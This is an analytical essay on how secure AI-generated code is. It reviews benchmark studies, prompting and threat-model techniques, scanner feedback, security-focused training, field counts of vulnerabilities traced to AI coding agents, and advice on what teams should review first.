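Ilya Kabanov tested several ways of getting models to use this knowledge. IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps* describes Kabanov as an MIT research affiliate who used to manage cloud AI safety and security at Google. Kabanov's research lab, The Weather Report, released the study in July 2026, and the security company that paid for the study distributes the full report.

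According to *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx's download page for the report, Checkmarx initiated and funded the study, but The Weather Report had full control over its design, models and conclusions. Checkmarx sells tools for finding security flaws, so it benefits from the result. But the main finding isn't unusual, because university researchers found the same kind of gap with SusVibes and LSCBench.

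Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks, using CyberSecEval for snippets and SusVibes for features in real projects. The models produced working code 83–95% of the time, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of the answers were both working and secure. In one test, the model that most often wrote correct code ranked last for security.

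Lagonsin gives the 24–36% as a share of all answers, while Checkmarx gives it as a share of working answers. The difference is small because most answers worked. If 36% of a model's working answers were secure, that would be 30–34% of all its answers.

Kabanov then tried four changes:

| Change | Secure-and-working rate | Other effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24–36% | |
| General instruction to follow security best practice | 1–8 points higher on repository tasks | |
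| More reasoning | No improvement in security | Half as many working solutions |
| Threat model before the code | 43–49% | |
| Threat model before the code and security review after it | 47–56% | Four to five times the computing cost |

A threat model describes what an attacker might try and how the program should prevent it. For the online shop's review page, it might state that a customer could submit HTML containing code, so the page must display reviews as plain text. To write a threat model, the AI model has to analyze the particular program, which a general instruction doesn't require.

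The threat model made the largest difference, raising the score by well over ten points, while the general instruction raised it by one or two. For one model with 200 tasks and a score near 30%, the standard error is about three points, so the smaller increase could easily be chance, but the larger one is very unlikely to be chance. The later review added only a few more points, and about half the tasks still failed.

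In several cases Kabanov examined, the model described the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code. The equivalent on the review page would be writing "display reviews as plain text" and then assigning the review to `innerHTML`. Eran Kinsbruner, a vice president at Checkmarx, calls this an "execution gap".

Ignorance can't explain the failures in such cases. In other tasks, the plan may have missed the risk or named a defence that was too weak. These cases don't show how common each kind of failure is, and a count would be useful because a better plan helps only where the plan was wrong.

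The scores may be somewhat too high. In Compagna's corrected results for the same four models on SusVibes, the secure-and-working rate was between 14.5% and 24.0%, depending on the model and harness. Part of the difference could come from Compagna disqualifying answers that reproduced a published repair from memory. Writing a threat model might also make a model more likely to reproduce the published repair, in which case the gain would be smaller for private code. That is speculation, though, and memory alone probably doesn't explain a gain of this size.

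### Why didn't more reasoning help?

Kabanov's result doesn't necessarily contradict Veracode's finding that reasoning models write safer code than other models, because Veracode compared different models, while Kabanov gave the same models more reasoning. GPT-5 may do better than an older model because of how OpenAI trained it, and a higher reasoning setting doesn't change its training.

Veracode's list also includes a comparison more like Kabanov's, in which OpenAI's o4 Mini got the same score with ordinary and high reasoning. So both studies fit the view that some models reason usefully about security, and that making a model reason longer doesn't give it this ability.

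Early reasoning may also improve security more than later reasoning. A model might notice an unsafe query almost at once, then use any further reasoning to make the program work. Requiring a threat model probably worked better because it made the model direct some of its effort to security.

The loss of working solutions is harder to explain. Agents that reason longer may run out of time or tokens before they finish, or make unnecessary changes to code that already worked. If time limits were the cause, a user who could wait longer might not see the same loss.

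### How much does a security instruction help?

Asking for secure code is the easiest solution, but its effect varies widely between studies. *CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models on cryptographic code, with five attempts at each prompt. A scanner found at least one flaw in 74.2% of answers to neutral prompts and 71.7% when the prompt asked for security. Both rates look far worse than Veracode's results for weak cryptography, probably because CIPHER also covers mistakes other than choosing a bad algorithm.

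| Study | What the models wrote | Effect of a general instruction on the share of secure answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* | Tasks with a known security risk | +62.5 points |
| *Eradicating the Unseen* | Programs prone to path traversal | +25 points |
| *Broken by Default* | Several kinds of code, including memory allocation in C | +4 points |
| *CIPHER* | Cryptographic code | +2.5 points |
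| Kabanov | Features in real projects | +1 to +8 points |

The studies used different models and definitions of security, so the table can't show exactly when an instruction works. An instruction most likely works best when the task has one obvious risk and a standard fix. In a large project, the model also has to work out which risk matters. With memory allocation, the model may tend so strongly towards unsafe code that a general reminder isn't enough.

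More specific advice sometimes helps. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* used BRACE, a system in which a language model first analyses the task and identifies the relevant CWE types. This raised the average safe code rate from 84.3% to 95.4% and improved the rate in all 18 combinations of model and language. The gain was largest where the general instruction had helped least.

The same idea helped much less on SusVibes. Zhao reports that agents gained only about three points in security when they chose the relevant CWE types themselves or received the correct ones, while the share of working answers fell by as much as seven points. An agent that knows a task involves an injection flaw, for instance, still has to work out which of the project's many inputs is dangerous and which input the program must still accept. Kabanov's threat models may have helped more because they were specific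 to the program, though the AI models were also newer.

Security instructions can reduce performance on ordinary programming problems too. *SecPI* (2026) found that they lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, by 4.1% for o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. A company that added such an instruction to every request might therefore get worse results on tasks with no security risk.

Asking a model to secure code it has already written can work better than asking for secure code at the start. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, a follow-up request to secure the code reduced the number of vulnerable answers from 76 to 42, compared with 56 when the first prompt asked for security. Models may recognise flaws more easily once the code is written. This is consistent with the self-review results in *Broken by Default* and the further gain from a review in Kabanov's study.

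Companies can also put the instructions in a reusable "skill" that an agent loads when needed. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that a skill for hardening code helped, as did a prompt that made robustness a condition for finishing the task. By comparison, upgrading from GPT-5.6 Luna to Terra reduced the rate at which agents reintroduced vulnerabilities by 13.8 points, but upgrading again to Sol increased it by 0.5 points.

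*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* suggests giving the model safe functions to use, because models tend to use whatever approach the prompt or library offers. For log injection, a company could provide a logging function that removes line breaks and tell the agent to use it for every log entry, so the agent wouldn't have to find out which variables contain user data. This seems particularly suited to flaws where the same fix is nearly always right. It is less useful for access control, where the rule depends on the application.

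### Feeding scanner warnings back to the model

Another approach is to run a scanner on the model's code and return any warnings to the model for repair. Each warning identifies the kind of flaw and its location, so the model no longer has to consider security unprompted.

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) designed two ways of using CodeQL warnings to help a model repair its code. One passed the warning directly to the model. The other first gave the warning and the code to GPT-4o, which explained the problem and suggested a repair. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve generated code, concludes that direct warnings help every model. Explanations from a stronger model mainly help models that follow instructions well, and they are not consistently better than direct warnings on real-world tasks.

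The review reports a similar result for FDSP, a method that uses the Python scanner Bandit. The model proposes several repairs and revises each one until Bandit no longer reports a flaw. Having a language model restate Bandit's report in ordinary words added only one or two percent. So the warning itself seems to provide most of the benefit, and current models should need an explanation even less.

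In another experiment from the review, the best model repaired 39 of 44 flaws that a scanner had found. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers relied on tools to decide whether each repair had worked.

How much this matters depends on the scanner's accuracy. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared human judgements of 1,080 pieces of generated code with the results from CodeQL and Semgrep, a scanner that looks for patterns in source code. The human reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%, but only 65% of Semgrep's results and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human judgement for the same sample.

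If those last two percentages cover all the samples, we can work out the kinds of error from the totals:

| Out of 100 samples | Semgrep | CodeQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure, and classified as secure | 43 | 51 |
| Secure, but flagged | 18 | 10 |
| Insecure, but classified as secure | 17 | 29 |
| Insecure, and flagged | 22 | 10 |

CodeQL would then have missed 29 of 39 insecure samples, and half of its warnings would have been false. A tool that labeled every sample secure would have been just as accurate. A model that fixed every real flaw CodeQL reported would still leave most of the insecure samples insecure. These results don't apply directly to Veracode's scanner or to the four flaws in its test, but they are strong evidence that a clean scan doesn't prove code is safe.

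Simple scanning rules also cannot detect some flaws. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) lists missing authorisation checks, mistakes in business rules and flaws that depend on runtime behaviour. Models did badly on access control in LSCBench, so scanner feedback helps least with one of their weakest areas.

A repair can also break the program. One method in *Beyond Passing Tests* rejects any new version that fails a functional test, however much it improves security. This rule is sensible, but if the tests cover only part of what the program should do, a repair can still break the rest.

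Developers can also give the model security tests with the task. For the user ID function, one test could run the `1 OR 1=1` attack. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) studied this approach with two model families and 16 CWE categories. The researchers note that these tests cover only the attacks someone has thought of, and may reject safe code that behaves in ways the tester didn't expect. Still, a test takes little effort to write when the risk is already known, and a failed test gives the model a concrete example of the problem.

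### Training models to write secure code

Training is the most direct way to change what a model does when nobody mentions security. SecPI fine-tuned existing reasoning models on about 1,300 examples of reasoning about security. Every model tested then produced a higher proportion of secure code, even with an ordinary prompt. A competing method, PurpCode, used reinforcement learning on 78,000 samples.

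SecPI's 1,300 training examples are probably far too few to teach a model everything it needs to know about secure programming, but they could be enough to make it use what it already knows.

Reinforcement learning can also include security in the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses this formula:

reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The functional score measures how well the code does on its tests, and the security score falls when Bandit reports a problem. A program that works perfectly but gets the worst possible security score receives 0.6. A secure program that works equally well receives 1.0, so the model is now rewarded more for writing secure code.

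However, putting too much weight on security in this formula could teach a model to write safe code that doesn't work. If the functional score is the share of tests passed, a program that does nothing fails them all but still gets 0.4 because it has no flaws. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.7, more than the working but insecure one. SecureCodeRL's pilot experiment can't show how serious this problem is, because Bandit found no flaws in any model's code, so the security score was always 1.

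*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) tries to prevent useless answers in another way. A separate model judges whether the code is vulnerable, and the model being trained loses some of its reward if its new code is very different in length or structure from what it wrote before. This avoids the need to write tests for every task, but similar code doesn't necessarily work, and some good repairs need a different structure. For example, replacing a Java `Statement` with a `PreparedStatement` changes several lines.

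The most encouraging results are for agents. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models to plan for security and test for it, then evaluated them on benchmarks not used in training. Every trained version improved on SusVibes and BaxBench. They also improved on SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary repairs to real software, so the security training didn't weaken their general programming ability.

SecureVibe's models had a smaller gap between working and secure answers on SusVibes than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A weaker model can have a small gap simply because it solves fewer tasks, so SecureVibe's models aren't necessarily the better choice. Their improvement over the same models before training is more convincing, and it suggests that they learned something more general than how to avoid the flaws in their training tasks.

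### Which explanation fits best?

The experiments most directly support the idea that models know more about security than they use, especially on short tasks. This idea explains why a single sentence in the prompt can make such a difference, and why models often recognise flaws in code they have just written.

But this explanation doesn't account for why models fail to use the knowledge in the first place, which the other two may explain. Public code could make the unsafe version the most familiar one, and training on functional tests would do little to change that. Models would also learn about vulnerabilities from security articles and published fixes, but would mostly apply that knowledge when a prompt was clearly about security.

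The training experiments fit this account, since adding security to a model's training changes its default behaviour. They don't prove that the missing reward caused the problem, because training might correct a habit that came entirely from old code. The data explanation is best supported where instructions barely help, as with memory allocation in C. It may also partly explain Java's low score in Veracode's test.

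None of the three fully explains the failures in large projects. In Kabanov's study, about half the tasks failed even with a threat model and a review, and naming the correct type of flaw helped very little in SusVibes. An agent may know the general rule but not understand the project well enough to apply it, especially if it has to follow data through many files.

An experiment could separate these problems by giving agents a threat model written by a security specialist who knows the project. If nearly all the working code were then secure, the main difficulty would be finding the risk. If many agents still left out the defence, as some did after writing their own plans, better planning wouldn't be enough, and someone would have to check the finished code against the plan.

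## What does the failure rate mean for software in use?

Every Veracode task involves a security choice, and no one reviews the answers before the scan. The share of AI-written code that is vulnerable in use should therefore be well below 44%, though it's unclear how far below.

### A worked example

Suppose again that 10% of functions involve such a choice, and that a team's AI tools write 1,000 functions. The number of flawed functions that reach users is then:

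flaws in use = functions × share with a choice × failure rate × (1 − share caught)

At the July failure rate and with no checks, that gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 44 flawed functions. The table shows how the number changes with review, and with the lower failure rates that Veracode reported in October:

| Share of flaws caught before release | July average (44% fail) | October average (38% fail) | October leaders (27% fail) |
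| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 44 | 38 | 27 |
| 50% | 22 | 19 | 14 |
| 80% | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The 10% is a guess. If 2% of the functions involved such a choice, there would be about nine flaws before review, and if 30% did, there would be 132. The number also depends on the frameworks used. Log injection accounts for over 40% of the failures in Veracode's averages, so a logging library that escapes line breaks would reduce the 44 flaws to about 25 before review.

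Studies of more ordinary code find lower rates. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the scanner Semgrep flagged 8.0% of the 285,249 Python functions that OpenAI's GPT models wrote. The researchers also built a benchmark from the functions most prone to problems. On 600 of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, wrote code with security findings about a third of the time. Choosing risky tasks can evidently raise the failure rate a lot, even for a better model.

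*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public GitHub files that their authors had credited to AI tools. Python had the highest flaw rate, with 12.1% of files containing at least one detectable flaw. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at "silent" pull requests from AI agents, which are proposed changes that nobody discussed. Of these, 98.53% made no net difference to the number of vulnerabilities in the project. Some may have fixed one flaw and added another, but most probably didn't touch security-related code.

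These rates all come from scanners, which can miss most of the flaws in a sample, so the true rates could be considerably higher. The rates also can't be averaged to replace the 44%, because they are based on different units (functions, files and changes).

### Does AI write half of all code?

Veracode states in its press release that AI writes roughly half of all committed code. In a blog post, it limits that statement to organisations with AI coding tools. It gives no source in either place.

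The "roughly half" figure may come from a survey by SonarSource, though there is no evidence that Veracode used it. According to *SonarSource State of Code 2026*, a blog post about the survey, more than 1,100 professional developers took part in early 2026, and AI's share of committed code was 42%. That share is an estimate from developers' answers rather than a count of code, and developers may find it hard to say who wrote a function that an assistant drafted and they then edited.

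AI-generated code is also difficult to count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched a collection of 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. It found 1,127,201 commits by GitHub Copilot's agent, 850,157 by Claude Code and 209,911 by Google's Jules. An earlier version of the collection contained none. The total is about 2.2 million commits, or one for every 80 repositories, which is far below half. But many repositories are inactive, and the search could have missed agents' work that left no recognisable trace.

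So "half" is plausible for companies that use these tools heavily, but unsupported for all code. Even if it were right, Veracode's infographic would go too far in applying the 44% to "half a codebase", because half of the code committed this year is much less than half of a codebase. If a program has a million lines and its developers add 100,000 in a year, half of them with AI, that year's AI code makes up less than 5% of the program.

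### Does more AI code mean more flaws?

Veracode's main argument in July was that a flat failure rate is more worrying when AI writes more code. The Next Web made the same point, writing that the rate had looked survivable while AI was an experiment. This argument doesn't account for the human-written code that AI replaces. If a person would otherwise have written the function, the number of flaws rises only if that person would have introduced fewer, or if the team now produces more code in total.

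Take the 1,000 functions again, 100 of them with a security choice, and suppose AI fails 44% of the time:

| Human failure rate | People write all 1,000 | AI writes half of 1,000 | AI writes half of 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30 flaws | 37 flaws | 56 flaws |
| 44% | 44 flaws | 44 flaws | 66 flaws |
| 60% | 60 flaws | 52 flaws | 78 flaws |

If people and AI introduce security flaws at the same rate, a growing share of AI-written code doesn't by itself change the overall rate. More code still means more flaws, unless the extra code is safer than the old.

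Veracode's argument becomes stronger once review is included. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of flaws but have time for only 1,000 functions. With a failure rate of 44% for everyone, 88 flaws get through. If the team then writes 1,500 functions and releases the extra 500 without review, those add 220 flaws, bringing the total to 308. A 50% increase in code has more than tripled the number of flaws in use.

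Some evidence suggests that review is a weak point. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites a SonarSource survey in which only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. SRLabs sells security audits and SonarSource sells scanners, so both have a reason to stress the problem, but most developers probably don't read everything carefully.

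If the volume argument is right, real applications should be getting worse. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security Report* gives mixed evidence. Overall flaw prevalence fell slightly, from 80% to 78%, but the figure for high-risk vulnerabilities rose from 8.3% to 11.3%. The share of organisations with security debt (flaws left unfixed for a long time) rose from 74% to 82%. Veracode's July blog post quotes the 36% relative rise in high-risk vulnerabilities but not the fall in prevalence.

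Neither trend reveals much about AI. Prevalence is a poor measure of how many flaws there are, because an application with one flaw presumably counts the same as one with a hundred. Security debt builds up slowly, so much of it must come from code written before the recent growth in AI use. The headline figures also don't separate AI-written code from other code.

### Would people do better?

Veracode hasn't published scores for human programmers on its 80 tasks, so the benchmark can't show whether AI code is more or less secure than the code it replaces. Programmers may well do badly too, especially on log injection, which many of them have never heard of.

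Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, repeats a claim that AI code has about 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, and says that secondary analyses cite Veracode data for it. The figure can't come from this benchmark unless Veracode has human results it hasn't published.

The largest direct comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, which covers 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C. The researchers took functions from open-source projects and had AI models write their own versions from descriptions of them. In Python, Semgrep flagged 15,835 of the human functions, or 5.6%, compared with 8.0% for the GPT models. The models' functions were about half as long, so their rate per line was probably closer to three times the human rate. In C, however, the models produced fewer high-severity memory flaws than people did.

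This design has the advantage that each pair of functions is meant to do the same job. But the people knew the rest of their project and could revise their work over years, while the models saw only a short description. The human functions may also do more, since the models' versions had about half as many branches. So it's hard to tell how much of the gap would remain if the people and models had worked under the same conditions.

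Comparisons of human and AI code are often unfair. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that the findings contradict each other. Licorish and colleagues compared human and model answers to the same 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human answers.

Other studies compare people who have an AI assistant with people who don't, which is closer to how most developers work. Sandoval and colleagues ran a randomised trial with novice programmers and found that assistants helped them a little in writing working code and didn't make the code less secure. But *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that participants in a trial by Perry and colleagues wrote significantly less secure code with an assistant and were more likely to believe it was secure. Both trials used assistants that are now several generations old,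 so they are weak evidence about current agents.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a more negative result from a study of more than 20,000 reported problems in real software. Llama-3.3, working alone, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers. But Llama-3.3 is an old model, and the developers could presumably draw on colleagues and their project's tests.

Some benchmarks make people look worse at writing secure code than they are. SusVibes and LSCBench consist of tasks where programmers had left a vulnerability, so the original human versions would score 0% for security. An early study of Copilot by Asare and colleagues also used only situations in which people had introduced flaws, in this case in C and C++ code. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the fix, but not every time. This result doesn't show that Copilot is safer than people, because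 the study left out the situations that people had handled correctly.

Veracode could fill this gap without much difficulty by having 40 professional developers each complete 20 of the tasks, with no mention of security. That would give it ten human answers per task to run through the same scanner. The result would matter more for the volume argument than testing another round of models. If developers passed 56% of the tasks, AI would be no worse than the people it replaces, but if they passed 80%, AI would be adding a lot of risk.

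### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Researchers can also look for harm directly by tracing published vulnerabilities back to the code that caused them. A group at Georgia Tech has done this since May 2025. According to its project page, the group starts from the change that fixed a vulnerability and uses the code's change history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. It then checks that change for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line naming Claude Code. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether the change caused the vulnerability.

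In April 2026, Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reported 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical and 25 high-risk. About 18 dated from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

These cases show that AI tools have introduced serious vulnerabilities into published software. The count understates the total because the method misses all closed-source software and AI code without a signature. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, says that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures. So the numbers can't show which tool is safest.

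The count also can't be turned into a failure rate. On 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 cases from 46,831 advisories. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, had a fix to trace, and the cases were about 0.7% of those. That doesn't mean AI causes less than 1% of vulnerabilities, because many published vulnerabilities are in code that people wrote years before agents existed.

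The rise from six to 35 is probably too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. More developers were using agents, and people were finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. Trent cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures rose from about 5,045 in January 2026 to over 10,700 in August. Even if all of that growth had happened by March, it would explain an increase from six to only about 13. Greater use of agents could easily explain the rest without any change in how secure their code was.

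The kinds of flaw are more useful for deciding what to check. Of the ten latest cases on the tracker in March, only one was of a type that Veracode tests for, an XSS flaw that let ordinary Discord users steal all the secrets of a program called Anchorr. At least three others were access control failures. In one, a program decided whom to trust by display name, so an attacker could get in by copying a trusted user's name. Five of the ten cases were in one project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, so the sample isn't representative, but it suggests that the four flaws Veracode tests for are a small part of the problem.

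Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, studied companies' own code, which the Georgia Tech project has no access to. According to Trent, Apiiro found that AI-assisted development reduced simple errors, but that there were 153% more design flaws and 322% more ways for users to gain privileges they shouldn't have, a little over four times as many as before. Without the starting numbers and the growth in code over the same period, we can't tell from these percentages whether each piece of code became less secure. Teams that adopted AI may also have been building new and more complex products.

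*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that AI commits in open-source projects routinely introduced security problems and other defects, and that developers never fixed a substantial share of them. In one project, hysteria2, Copilot introduced a command injection risk, which a later commit removed, also with Copilot's help. However, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that AI commits came before human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The researchers think this is because developers mostly give agents maintenance work, so it isn't good evidence that agents write better code. The finding also covers bugs in general, most of which aren't vulnerabilities.

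It is hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code, which limits all of this work. *Agent or Human?* (2026) notes that an agent's signature on a commit depends on the tool's settings, so a model may have written all of an unsigned commit. It also notes that people revise agents' code after accepting it, so a mistake in a signed commit may be a person's.

### What should a team check first?

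The field evidence suggests starting with access control. SRLabs says security problems concentrate in code that controls permissions, moves money, or changes the state of an account or order. Hanqing Zhao advises teams to review AI code as they would a junior developer's, with particular care for input handling and authentication. None of this is specific to AI, but models do badly on access control in the benchmarks that test it.

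For changes to such code, SRLabs recommends writing down what must always be true, adding at least one test that tries something that should fail, and finding a reviewer who can explain the change without a tool's help. In an online shop, the rule might be that customers can see only their own orders. The test would log in as one customer, request another's order, and pass only if the shop refused. Such a test takes a few minutes to write and would catch a flaw that a scanner would probably miss.

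Reviewers should probably look next at code that passes outside data into things like hand-built web pages, system commands, file paths and database queries (particularly in Java). *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) examined 675 security-related changes by AI agents, out of more than 33,000. Recurring weaknesses included injection, path traversal and inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can sometimes use to make a program very slow. Changes meant to improve security therefore need review as well.

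Fixing log injection is usually not urgent, even though it had the lowest score in Veracode's test. Configuring the logging library once is easier than reviewing every line that writes to a log.

### What does a better model buy?

In the worked example, a model that passes 50% of Veracode's tasks would write 50 flawed functions, and a model that passes 73% would write 27. If review catches half of the flaws, 25 flawed functions from the weaker model would reach users, compared with about 14 from the better one. A team that kept the weaker model but improved its review to catch 80% of flaws would release ten. Making both changes would reduce that to about five. Choosing a better model is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and leaves reviewers with fewer flaws to find.

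The best models gain much of their lead on XSS, so a team whose web framework already prevents most XSS could benefit much less from them than their scores suggest. To get better evidence, a team could take its own code from before some past security fixes and ask each candidate model to write the affected functions again.

In the July blog post, Veracode advises companies to consider security when they choose a model, check code as it is written, fix the most dangerous flaws first and keep track of where they use AI. This advice is mostly sensible. The press release also recommends Veracode's own products, but the benchmark tested models without them, so the results aren't evidence that those products help.

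Some of these products check third-party packages for a risk that the 80 tasks don't measure. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker could register one of those names and wait for someone to install it. In an independent study by Spracklen and colleagues, which Trent cites, about 20% of the packages that 16 models recommended didn't exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated the same prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

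The better evidence for scanning comes from experiments in which other researchers gave warnings back to models and got safer code. Those experiments used CodeQL and Bandit, so a team can scan its code without buying Veracode's scanner. A team that already scans every change would probably gain more from having its reviewers focus on access control than from adding another scanner.
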